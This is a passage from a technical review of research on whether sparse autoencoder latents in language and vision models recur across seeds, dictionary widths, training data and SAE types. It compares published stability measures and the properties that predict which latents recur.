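Overlap between seeds varies by layer, but the pattern differs between Pythia and GPT-2. On Pythia 160M, Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers and less in the early layers and the last one. Gerasimov and colleagues' narrowest Pythia SAEs fit this pattern, with 42% of latents stable in layer 4, 51% in layer 7 and 46% in layer 10. On GPT-2, they trained 21 SAEs per layer and found that the stable share rose with depth while the unstable share fell.

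Overlap also depends on which part of the layer the SAEs are trained on, though again not consistently. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained on MLP outputs than between SAEs trained on the residual stream. Their 42% comes from an MLP, while the other studies used the residual stream, but this difference alone is unlikely to explain why their figure is lower.

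The low overlap on Llama 3 8B could come from the larger model, the wider SAEs, or both. Paulo and Belrose scaled the width with the model, so the Llama SAEs had four times as many latents as those for Pythia 160M, and their experiments show that width alone reduces overlap.

Other comparisons give little reason to blame the size of the model:

- Gemma 2 2B has about 16 times as many parameters as Pythia 160M or GPT-2. With 16,384 latents, all three of its layers had a larger stable share than any of the layers that Gerasimov and colleagues tested in the two smaller models.
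- Song and colleagues found a PW-MCC of 0.79 for TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, against 0.82 on Pythia 160M, even though the Gemma dictionaries were four times as wide.
- Lim and colleagues found stable shares of 64% on Pythia 70M, 67% on Pythia 160M and 56% on Pythia 410M. The SAEs for the largest of these had only half as much training.

None of these comparisons isolates model size perfectly. Dictionaries of equal width are less overcomplete in a larger model because its activations have more dimensions. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 16,384 latents are about seven per dimension, compared with 21 in GPT-2. But even with 65,536 latents, or 28 per dimension, Gemma's stable share was 48–59%, at least as high as GPT-2's 34–48% at the narrowest width.

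### Training length

In every study that varied training length, runs agreed more after longer training. In Lim and colleagues' experiments at k = 64 and k = 128, the stable share rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. At k = 256 it stayed near zero, so training for up to 1 billion tokens did not prevent the collapse.

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to when agreement between seeds has stopped improving. On Liu's modular-arithmetic transformer, the reconstruction loss of TopK SAEs levelled off by epoch 20, but the similarity between decoders from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Liu also reports this delay on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Researchers who stop training when the loss flattens may therefore get a dictionary that depends heavily on the seed.

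Some published comparisons may have stopped training too early. Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, and the PW-MCC of their BatchTopK SAEs was still rising at the end. The difference on Pythia 160M, where BatchTopK scored 0.77 and TopK 0.82, may therefore be partly due to the two types converging at different speeds.

More training does not remove the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 for between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents, which recur in almost no runs, fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%, or roughly 1,300 of 16,384. It was already about 10% at 1 billion tokens, the length of their main experiment, so ten times as much training removed only about a fifth of the unstable latents. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, though more and more slowly, so latents that recurred in some runs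 were recurring more consistently.

Short training also cannot explain the low overlap on Pythia 160M. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, or about 244,000 tokens per latent. Gerasimov and colleagues used only about 61,000 per latent in their main experiment and found much more overlap.

### Whether ReLU or TopK SAEs agree more

The studies contradict one another about the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose compared several types on GPT-2 and found that ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues also worked on GPT-2 and found a large difference in the same direction:

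| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Song and colleagues found the reverse on both of their models. Their comparison also included Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, and P-Anneal SAEs, which gradually change the L1 penalty into something closer to a count of active latents. The numbers are PW-MCC:

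| SAE type | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The choice of measure cannot explain the conflicting results, even though PW-MCC is an average and the other two studies count latents above a threshold. If the average cosine is 0.47, at most 68% of pairs can reach 0.7, because 0.68 × 0.7 already exceeds 0.47. In Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAE with 62 active latents, 81% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, so at least 77% of latents had a match in an average run. This is above the 68% limit, so the two sets of ReLU SAEs would differ under either measure.

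Gerasimov and colleagues allow several latents to match the same one in another run, which could still have inflated the ReLU SAEs' score on GPT-2 if those SAEs had many near-duplicates. However, Paulo and Belrose used one-to-one matching and also found more overlap with ReLU.

Tuning does not explain the reversal either. Song and colleagues picked the most consistent setting for every type, so each had the same advantage. On Pythia, the best L1 penalty was the strongest they tried, so a stronger one might have raised ReLU's score. But the best k for TopK was also at the edge of its range. On Gemma, the best settings for both types were well inside their ranges, and TopK was still ahead by 0.22.

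Dead latents are the most plausible explanation. Song and colleagues report that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had more dead or rarely active latents than TopK and Gated SAEs. For the ReLU SAEs on Pythia, the histogram of similarities peaked at zero, which they attribute to dead latents. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, so every dead latent lowers it.

For dead latents to explain the ReLU SAEs' lower mean cosine of 0.47, roughly half of their latents would have to be dead. This estimate assumes that the living latents match as well as those of the TopK SAEs, with a mean cosine of 0.82, and that the dead ones match only at chance level, about 0.15. The same calculation for Gemma gives just under a third. These rates are high, but Gao and colleagues saw higher ones without measures to prevent dead latents.

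The ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 cannot have had many dead latents, because dead latents should have no match in other runs and at most 0.6% of the latents in these SAEs were unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term that trains inactive latents, which probably kept nearly all latents alive. The results of all three studies therefore fit together if ReLU SAEs agree across seeds more than TopK SAEs when their latents survive, and less when many die. Recomputing Song and colleagues' scores with only living latents would test this directly.

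The JumpReLU results support the idea that training details matter more than the choice of architecture. In the same study, JumpReLU's PW-MCC was 0.49 on Pythia and 0.74 on Gemma, a larger difference than the one between TopK and ReLU on Gemma. Song and colleagues again report dead latents on Pythia.

On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs but reconstructed activations less accurately. With about the same number of active latents, the explained variance was 0.833 for ReLU and 0.892 for TopK, so ReLU left about 55% more of the variance unexplained. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a clear trade-off between stability and reconstruction. ReLU SAEs may agree more only because they capture less, perhaps just the parts of the activations that are easiest to find.

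Their own results suggest that this is only part of the reason. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 had almost the same explained variance (0.856 and 0.862), but the ReLU SAE had a larger share of stable latents (76% against 62%) and far fewer unstable ones. This greater stability came with a less sparse code, with nearly three times as many active latents. JumpReLU was also more stable than TopK, with a much smaller loss of sparsity. At an explained variance of 0.902, it had 60% stable latents against 50% for TopK, with 93 active latents instead of 80.

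It is less clear why TopK SAEs disagree more when dead latents are not the cause. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK's discontinuity makes an already non-convex training problem worse. A tiny change in an activation can push one latent out of the top k and bring another in at full strength. But JumpReLU is also discontinuous, since a latent jumps from zero to its threshold value, and on GPT-2 it had only about a third as many unstable latents as TopK at the same explained variance.

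Gerasimov and colleagues instead attribute the instability to the hard limit on the number of active latents. TopK and BatchTopK gave almost identical results on GPT-2, so applying the limit to each token or to a whole batch made little difference. They note that their JumpReLU SAEs, like the ReLU ones, had a penalty on activity instead of this limit, which may be why the JumpReLU SAEs were more stable. Nobody has yet varied the limit, the penalty and the discontinuity separately.

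### Vision models

SAEs trained on image models also disagree across seeds. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained each SAE four times on the same images, changing only the seed. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, the mean cosine after one-to-one matching was about 0.5. The SAEs reconstructed activations better than older dictionary methods, such as variants of non-negative matrix factorisation, but were less stable. In one example, the second most important direction for recognising a rabbit in one run had a cosine of only 0.58 with its closest match in another run. As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues interpret the mean of 0.5 to mean that half of the concepts survive a new seed and unrelated ones replace the rest. The mean alone cannot establish this, since it would also be 0.5 if every latent had a partner at that cosine. The proportion of one half is also not a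 fixed property of DINOv2, because Li's overlap figures for the same model differed widely between two combinations of layer and width.

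## Runs that differ in training data, data order or dictionary size

Two SAEs that differ only in their seed can have all the same latents and miss the same features, because they have the same width and were trained on the same text. To find those missing features, researchers have to change a design choice, such as the dictionary size or the training data. Any such change also requires a new training run, so a drop in overlap is informative only if it is larger than the drop caused by a new seed alone.

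### Adding latents from a wider dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). They trained eight ReLU SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and compared them using a method they call stitching.

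An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its active latents, so researchers can add a latent from one SAE to another without retraining either. Suppose a narrow SAE leaves an error r on some input, and we add a latent from a wider SAE with activation a and a decoder vector d of length one. The new squared error is

‖r − ad‖² = ‖r‖² − 2a(d·r) + a²

The error falls only if d·r is greater than a/2, so the extra latent helps only if the narrow SAE had missed more than half of what the latent adds. If the narrow SAE already covered most of it, the reconstruction now includes it twice and the error rises.

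Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sort the wider SAE's latents by cosine similarity to those in the narrower one. A latent is "novel" if its cosine similarity with every decoder vector in the narrower SAE is below 0.7, and otherwise a "reconstruction latent", a variant of something the narrower SAE already has. When they stitched latents from the SAE of width 1,536 into the one of width 768, novel latents tended to lower the error and reconstruction latents tended to raise it.

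By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel. Adding all of them to the narrower SAE cut its error by almost 10%, which closed about half of the gap between the two SAEs. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the narrower dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

Reconstruction latents have to replace existing latents rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues link each one to every latent in the narrower SAE whose cosine similarity to it is above the threshold, then swap each linked group as a whole. They moved in small steps from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping groups. The swaps usually reduced the number of active latents, because the wider SAE represents the same information more sparsely.

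Changing only the seed leaves far fewer latents unmatched than changing the dictionary size. Between SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, compared with 57% of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents. The second figure is lower partly because 1,536 latents cannot all have separate partners among 768, but that does not explain why the unmatched latents reduced the error. Two SAEs of width 768 could agree almost completely and both lack a latent for "make sure", and comparing seeds would not reveal the omission.

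Leask and colleagues repeated the test on two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In this pair, a cosine similarity of about 0.4 separated the latents that added new information from those that did not. Many latents between 0.4 and 0.7 added nothing new, even though the usual threshold of 0.7 would count them as unmatched. Low overlap at that threshold can therefore exaggerate how much the information in two dictionaries differs.

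### Latents that combine simpler ones

Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the narrower SAE. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and uses two of them to represent a blue square. A wider SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and uses only one. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine combinations over the six simpler features.

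To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each decoder vector. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that include scientists, Germany and famous people. Given explanations of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so much of what the larger SAE learned is not a sum of these parts.

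Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and they advise choosing the width to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. Stitching shows that the narrower SAE in each pair was incomplete. A much wider SAE might be complete, but the meta-SAE results make it a less promising source of atomic features, because a wider dictionary has more room for combinations like "blue square".

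### Finding a narrow dictionary inside a wider one

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a LessWrong post, matches latents between TopK SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. A latent counts as matched if its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary passes a cosine threshold. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, 89% of the latents in an SAE of width 3,072 had a match in one of width 12,288. Only 26% of the larger SAE's latents had a match in the smaller one, but one-to-one matching could not have exceeded 25%, because the smaller SAE has a quarter as many latents.

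When only the seed differed, 83% of latents had a match between two SAEs of width 3,072, and 55% did between two of width 12,288. A latent in the narrow dictionary was thus slightly more likely to have a match in a dictionary four times as wide (89%) than in another of its own width (83%). The SAEs of different widths shared a seed, which may have given them some of the same initial weights and raised the 89% figure. Even so, these results show no sign that widening a dictionary loses more of the old latents than retraining with a new seed does.

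Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, made a similar comparison on a small transformer that generates molecules written as strings of text. They trained ReLU SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 latents on each of its six layers. These widths are 4, 8 and 16 times the number of dimensions. For each latent in a narrower SAE they found the highest cosine with any latent in a wider one, and they counted it as recovered if that cosine was above 0.9:

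| Layer | Mean nearest cosine, 8x in 16x | Recovered, 8x in 16x | Recovered, 4x in 8x | Recovered, 4x in 16x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 23% | 46% | 47% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 74% | 68% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 65% | 58% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 61% | 45% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 53% | 35% | 27% |

Random directions would give a mean of about 0.16. From layer 1 onward, the mean stays high while recovery falls. Varadi and colleagues regard this as consistent with feature splitting, since a latent that splits has very similar latents in the wider SAE but no exact copy. They do not explain why layer 0 is an exception.

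They offer these results as a response to Paulo and Belrose's finding that features depend on the seed. But they trained no pair of SAEs that differed only in the seed, so the results don't show how much of the loss in the deeper layers comes from width and how much from retraining. The last two columns give some indication. From layer 1 onward, the 16x SAE always recovered fewer of the 4x SAE's latents than the 8x SAE did. Both comparisons involve a second training run, so retraining alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The 16x SAE also recovered most of the 8x SAE's latents, so it wasn't simply a poor SAE. Width itself therefore seems to change the latents, and larger differences in width seem to change them more.

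### Training on different text

A latent can recur across seeds because it reflects the training text, whether or not it matters to the model. Testing for this requires training on different text. The LessWrong post compared SAEs with 12,288 latents, each trained on one of four datasets: OpenWebText, the Pile, RedPajama (another large general collection) and TinyStories (simple synthetic children's stories).

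| Training text of the two SAEs | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| TinyStories, two seeds | 56% |
| OpenWebText, two seeds | 55% |
| Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| Pile and TinyStories | 11% |
| RedPajama and TinyStories | 6% |

Every change of training text lowered the overlap well below the seed-only baseline, even though the SAEs trained on different texts used the same seed and so probably began with the same weights. Changing the text also lowered the overlap more than changing the type of SAE or its sparsity. On OpenWebText, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs shared 54% of their latents, and SAEs with k = 16 and k = 64 shared 43%.

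The TinyStories results are easy to explain. An SAE trained only on children's stories has no examples from which to learn latents for legal citations or code, even if the language model represents both. The 29% for the Pile and RedPajama is more surprising because both datasets are broad. Stitching could help explain it. If adding each SAE's unmatched latents to the other reduced the other's error on ordinary text, each would have missed something the model represents. If it did not, the two SAEs would have captured much the same information but divided it differently among their latents.

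The post doesn't compare two SAEs on the Pile that differ only in seed, but *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) does. Its two TopK SAEs, of the same width and trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, shared 54% of their latents on the Pile. That comparison used a higher k and stricter one-to-one matching than the post, so the baseline for the post's setting may be higher than 54%, and the post's 29% is clearly below it.

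### Training on the model's own text

Cho and colleagues asked whether the choice of text also affects agreement between seeds. They suspected that SAEs become unstable when trained on text unlike the language model's training data. To avoid this, they had each language model generate the text for training its SAEs, prompted with only the beginning-of-text token. For each dataset they trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds, paired the decoder vectors by Hungarian matching and counted the pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

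They first compared the model's own text with three collections of instructions and answers, a format that the Pythia models were not specifically trained on:

| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The larger model's own text gave the most agreement, by almost 7 percentage points. For the smaller model, only FLAN was clearly worse. Agreement also fell when the text came from the other Pythia model instead of the model itself, from 29.1% to 22.9% for the larger model and from 71.5% to 68.9% for the smaller.

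For GPT-2, Gemma 2B and three Llama models, SAEs trained on the Pile agreed more with each other than SAEs trained on the model's own text. SAEs trained on FineWeb, a large web collection, also agreed more, except for GPT-2. Many of these differences were below 2 percentage points, but for Llama 3.2 3B, agreement was 18% with the model's own text and 22% with either web collection. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what the models learned, while their generated text began with too narrow a range of words.

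Each of these percentages comes from a single pair of SAEs, so differences of a point or two mean little. Training was also short, at roughly 5,000 to 9,000 tokens per latent, compared with 244,000 in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment. Agreement rises with training, so a text that an SAE learns from faster would show higher agreement here even if all the texts eventually reached the same level. Short training may also be why the two SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B shared only 9–11% of their latents.

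Higher agreement across seeds did not mean better latents by the study's other measures. SAEs trained on the model's own text agreed less than the web-trained ones but beat them in 12 of 18 text-classification tests.

The study does not compare dictionaries trained on different texts with each other, so it does not show whether training on the model's own text produces different latents or only changes how consistent they are. The amount of text also matters. Ghosh and colleagues found few close matches between an SAE trained on 5 million tokens and one trained on 500 million.

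### The order of the training data

No published study appears to have changed batch order alone on a language model. Two studies, one by Paulo and Belrose and one by Song and colleagues, kept the order fixed and varied only the initial weights, according to Brzozowski and Chung, who checked the code of one of the two. Other studies changed several things at once. In *SALVE (2025)*, for example, ten autoencoders differed in both their initial weights and the shuffling of the data. Each learned a distinct set of latents, but the design cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

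In Braun and colleagues' GPT-2 study, the same seed determined both the initial weights and the sample of text. Their ordinary SAEs agreed across seeds, so the sample and its order probably had little effect on them. The SAEs trained only to preserve the model's final predictions did not agree, and either the initial weights or the data could be the cause.

Brzozowski and Chung came closest to testing the effect of data order when they started pairs of TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M from identical decoder vectors. After training, matched latents in these pairs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for pairs with different random starts. Batch order may account for some of the remaining disagreement, but so may the encoders' initial weights.

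An experiment could isolate the effect of data order by training two SAEs from identical initial weights on the same text in different orders. If their dictionaries differed as much as those of SAEs with different initial weights, researchers would have to publish the exact data order as well as the initial weights to make a dictionary reproducible.

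## Properties of the latents that recur

Some latents recur across seeds more often than others. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, about half of the latents had a match in at least 91 of 95 other runs, while a tenth matched in four or fewer. If some observable property separated these groups, researchers could use a single dictionary to predict which latents would recur in other runs. The candidates so far are how often a latent fires, what it responds to, how much the model's output depends on it, and where its decoder vector lies relative to the others.

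### How often a latent fires

Song and colleagues report the clearest link with frequency. They paired the latents of two TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M by Hungarian matching and grouped the pairs by how often they fire:

| Activations per million tokens | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 0.514 | 0.280 | 127 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 0.742 | 0.295 | 2,542 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 0.837 | 0.209 | 10,013 |
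| 1,200–26,700 | 0.888 | 0.157 | 3,548 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 0.964 | 0.087 | 33 |

Gated, JumpReLU and ordinary ReLU SAEs showed the same trend. However, the two extreme groups contain only 160 of the 16,263 pairs, and similarity varies widely within most groups. These figures imply that the grouping accounts for only about 6% of the variance in similarity, so frequency is a weak predictor of whether a particular latent will recur.

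Part of the trend may also come from how Song and colleagues define a pair's frequency, which is the lower of its two latents' frequencies. Even if frequency had no effect on recurrence, the two latents in a good match would fire about equally often, while those in a bad match would have unrelated frequencies. The lower of two unrelated frequencies tends to be low, so bad matches would still collect in the low-frequency groups.

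Paulo and Belrose avoided this problem by measuring frequency in only one SAE, over 10 million tokens. Their results agree with those of Song and colleagues at the extremes. The latents that fired most often had a counterpart in all eight other runs, and those that fired least often had none. Between these extremes, the relation was not monotonic. Many unmatched latents fired more often than the average latent with a counterpart in every run, and frequency seemed to fall as similarity rose.

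Gerasimov and colleagues found that, on GPT-2, stable latents fired on an average of 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%. A few very active latents could account for much of the gap between these averages.

Lim and colleagues measured how well frequency predicts whether a latent is stable, meaning it had a match in both of two other runs, or unstable, meaning it had a match in neither. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Frequency alone scored 0.61 on Pythia 70M, about 0.57 on Pythia 160M and 0.49 on GPT-2 small.

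Two features of the design make frequency look less predictive here than in Song and colleagues' table. First, Lim and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens (about 76 times per million), a cutoff above the two rarest groups in the table, where similarity was lowest. Second, their classifier can only rank latents by increasing or decreasing frequency, so it would miss a relation like the one Paulo and Belrose found. Still, the exclusion removed under 3% of the latents in their main Pythia 70M runs, so for the great majority of latents, frequency is a poor guide to whether they recur.

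### What the latents respond to

Paulo and Belrose asked whether the latents that fail to recur are the meaningless ones. They had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent from 40 text examples that activated it. The same model then used the explanation to pick which of a set of new passages activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score across the two SAEs they examined was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored above 0.8.

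Latents that appeared in more of the nine runs had better explanations on average. But many latents that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. This latent's assigned partner in the other run responded to single characters or short fragments inside longer words, often in languages other than English. The two latents had a similarity of 0.10, which is lower than the roughly 0.15 that the best of 32,768 random directions would reach.

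Paulo and Belrose picked this example for the gap between the two scores, so it is extreme. The second SAE may still represent the information, since several broader latents, such as ones for legal citations and country names, could together cover the same passages. But anyone reading through the second dictionary would probably find no single latent with this meaning.

Song and colleagues' results suggest that poorly matched pairs typically differ in meaning in this way. They had GPT-4.1 explain both latents in a pair and rate the similarity of the explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those below 0.2 averaged about 2. Each average comes from only 20 pairs.

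Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable and unstable latents also differ in the kind of thing they respond to. Typical explanations of unstable latents mention the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, or words containing "cran". Typical stable latents respond to reflexive pronouns, or to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. To measure the difference, they counted how often certain words appeared in the explanations, leaving out those with a detection score of 0.7 or lower. The columns group latents by reappearance probability:

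| Word in the explanation | Below 0.05 | 0.05–0.10 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.95 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| construction | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

Unstable latents thus respond more to spelling, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones respond more to how words work together. The contrast is sharpest for latents that almost never recur. Latents with a match in 5–10% of runs are still very unstable, but their explanations mention phrases five times as often as the explanations for that group.

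The difference is large enough for a language model to sort latents by their explanations alone. Gerasimov and colleagues showed 50 explanations from each group, labelled only 0 or 1, to GPT-5 and asked it to label another 100, of which it got 88 right.

Rarity could explain why latents for spelling tend to be less stable, so spelling itself may not be the cause. Fragments such as "cran" are rare, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not compare explanations of latents with equal frequency. In this SAE, a latent whose explanation mentions a substring is also more likely to be stable than unstable. Only 11.3% of stable latents had such explanations, but stable latents were far more numerous, so this comes to about 740 latents, compared with about 400 unstable ones.

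### Removing stable and unstable latents

If unstable latents did as much work as stable ones, each run would rely heavily on parts that other runs lack. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by deleting latents from an SAE's code and measuring the damage:

1. They drew N stable latents at random and set their activations to zero on every token.
2. They decoded the remaining activations and calculated the explained variance of the result.
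3. They put this reconstruction back into GPT-2 in place of the original activation, ran the later layers and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.
4. They did the same with 4N unstable latents, and repeated the whole procedure with ten random draws for each N.

The comparison removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents fire less often. Removing equal numbers would delete far more activity from the stable group, which alone would cause more damage. Firing frequency alone would justify a factor of about 2.4, but more of the stable latents fire very strongly, and the factor of four was meant to roughly match total activation. With N = 100, the 100 stable latents fire a total of 0.44 times per token and the 400 unstable ones 0.72 times, so the comparison removes more firings from the unstable group.

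Removing unstable latents barely changed the explained variance, while removing far fewer stable ones reduced it substantially. The next-token loss followed the same pattern. Deleting latents also shortens the reconstructed vector, which could by itself disturb the later layers, so Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with the vector scaled back to its original length.

The result for explained variance is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an SAE leaves an error r on some token, and we remove a latent with activation a and a decoder vector d of length one. The squared error becomes

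‖r + ad‖² = ‖r‖² + 2a(d·r) + a²

If r is roughly perpendicular to d, the error grows by a². One activation of strength 2 then adds as much error as four of strength 1, although the four have twice the total activation. So even among latents with the same total activation, those that fire more strongly add more error. The next-token loss is a more informative test because it depends on how the model uses the information.

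Both measures are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that fires on one token in 100,000 could be essential for those tokens and still hardly affect either average. The experiment shows that unstable latents matter little for GPT-2's typical predictions, but it doesn't rule out that a few matter a great deal in unusual cases.

Results from image models are less uniform. Latents that recur usually carry more of the signal, but not in every SAE. Li looked for latents whose removal had nearly the same effect as removing their partners in all four other runs. Of the 640 latents he sampled in each setting, 50 qualified in layer 6 of DINOv2, 211 in SigLIP and 368 in layer 11 of DINOv2. He then compared the variance these latents reconstruct with that of 200 random sets of equal size from the same SAE. The qualifying latents reconstructed more than every random set in all five SAEs for layer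 6 of DINOv2 and in four of the five for SigLIP, but in only one of the five for layer 11 of DINOv2. In two other layer 11 SAEs, they reconstructed more than only 50 and 28 of the 200 random sets.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents is expensive. Lim and colleagues tried to identify them from one run, using six statistics that are cheap to compute. Besides frequency, these are:

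- mean activation, the average strength of a latent when it fires;
- reconstruction contribution, the average rise in squared error when they set the latent to zero on tokens where it fires;
- neighbour crowding, the mean cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary;
- the length of the latent's encoder vector;
- the latent's encoder offset, which affects how easily it fires.

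They fitted a logistic regression to these statistics for TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M with k = 64, and tested it on latents that they had held out. It reached an AUROC of 0.869:

| Statistic | AUROC alone | Loss when removed from the six |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Encoder length | 0.614 | 0.009 |
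| Frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder offset | 0.545 | 0.004 |

The second and third rows are further evidence that stable latents tend to matter more each time they fire. Both statistics count only tokens on which the latent fires, so firing frequency cannot directly produce the result. We would expect this pattern from the training objective, because learning directions with large activations reduces squared error more.

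Crowding was the best single predictor of recurrence, and latents in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. They reasoned that every run should find an isolated direction because the SAE has no alternative to it. In a crowded region, several latents share a small part of the space, and each run could divide it up differently, much as three decoder vectors can rotate freely when the data lie on a circle.

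Crowding might produce matches by luck, because a latent is more likely to have a neighbour within the 0.7 threshold if the other dictionary is also crowded. Lim and colleagues tested this with a randomly rotated copy of the other dictionary. No latent had a match above 0.7 in the copy, so they labelled the latents with the highest similarities as stable, keeping the same share as before. Crowding predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.501, which is about chance level.

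The rotation only partly addresses this concern, because it also moves the crowded regions of the two dictionaries apart. In the real comparison, these regions may coincide, and a latent there could match one of several neighbours. The correlations between the activations of matched latents are a better test. They were highest in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, at 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. When Lim and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.5 with the match in both other runs, the six statistics predicted stability as well as before (0.872). Latents in crowded regions therefore seem to be matched with their true counterparts.

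Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts, for which every run learns many latents, while isolated latents may be accidents of initialization. Crowding may instead reflect how much a latent has learned. A random direction in Pythia 70M's 512 dimensions would have an average cosine of only about 0.15 with its ten nearest neighbours among 8,192 random directions. A latent that had barely moved from its random start would therefore look isolated, and it would not recur because its start differed in every run. Consistent with this explanation, the six statistics separated stable from unstable latents even better after only 50 million tokens, when many latents had presumably moved little, with an AUROC of 0.937. Comparing each latent's final direction with its initial one would test the explanation.

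The classifier also worked on SAEs that it was not fitted to. Between seeds, it lost almost nothing. Across models, Lim and colleagues first rescaled each statistic to have the same mean and spread in the new SAE, which requires no second run:

| Model tested | Fitted on Pythia 70M | Fitted on the same model | Frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.571 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.556 |
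| GPT-2 small | 0.772 | 0.823 | 0.494 |

Without the rescaling, the AUROC for GPT-2 was 0.414, worse than guessing, because reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as widely in GPT-2 as in Pythia 70M and outweighed the other statistics.

Transfer across training lengths was much weaker. A classifier fitted after 50 million tokens scored at most 0.697 on the same SAEs after 1 billion. Only 15% of the labelled latents were stable at 50 million tokens, compared with 76% at 1 billion, so the stable and unstable groups were quite different at the two points. Anyone using such a classifier would need one fitted to SAEs with a similar amount of training. Accuracy also fell to 0.708 at k = 256. Lim and colleagues tested only TopK SAEs, with one layer per model and the same data order in every run.

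### Unreal or under-trained

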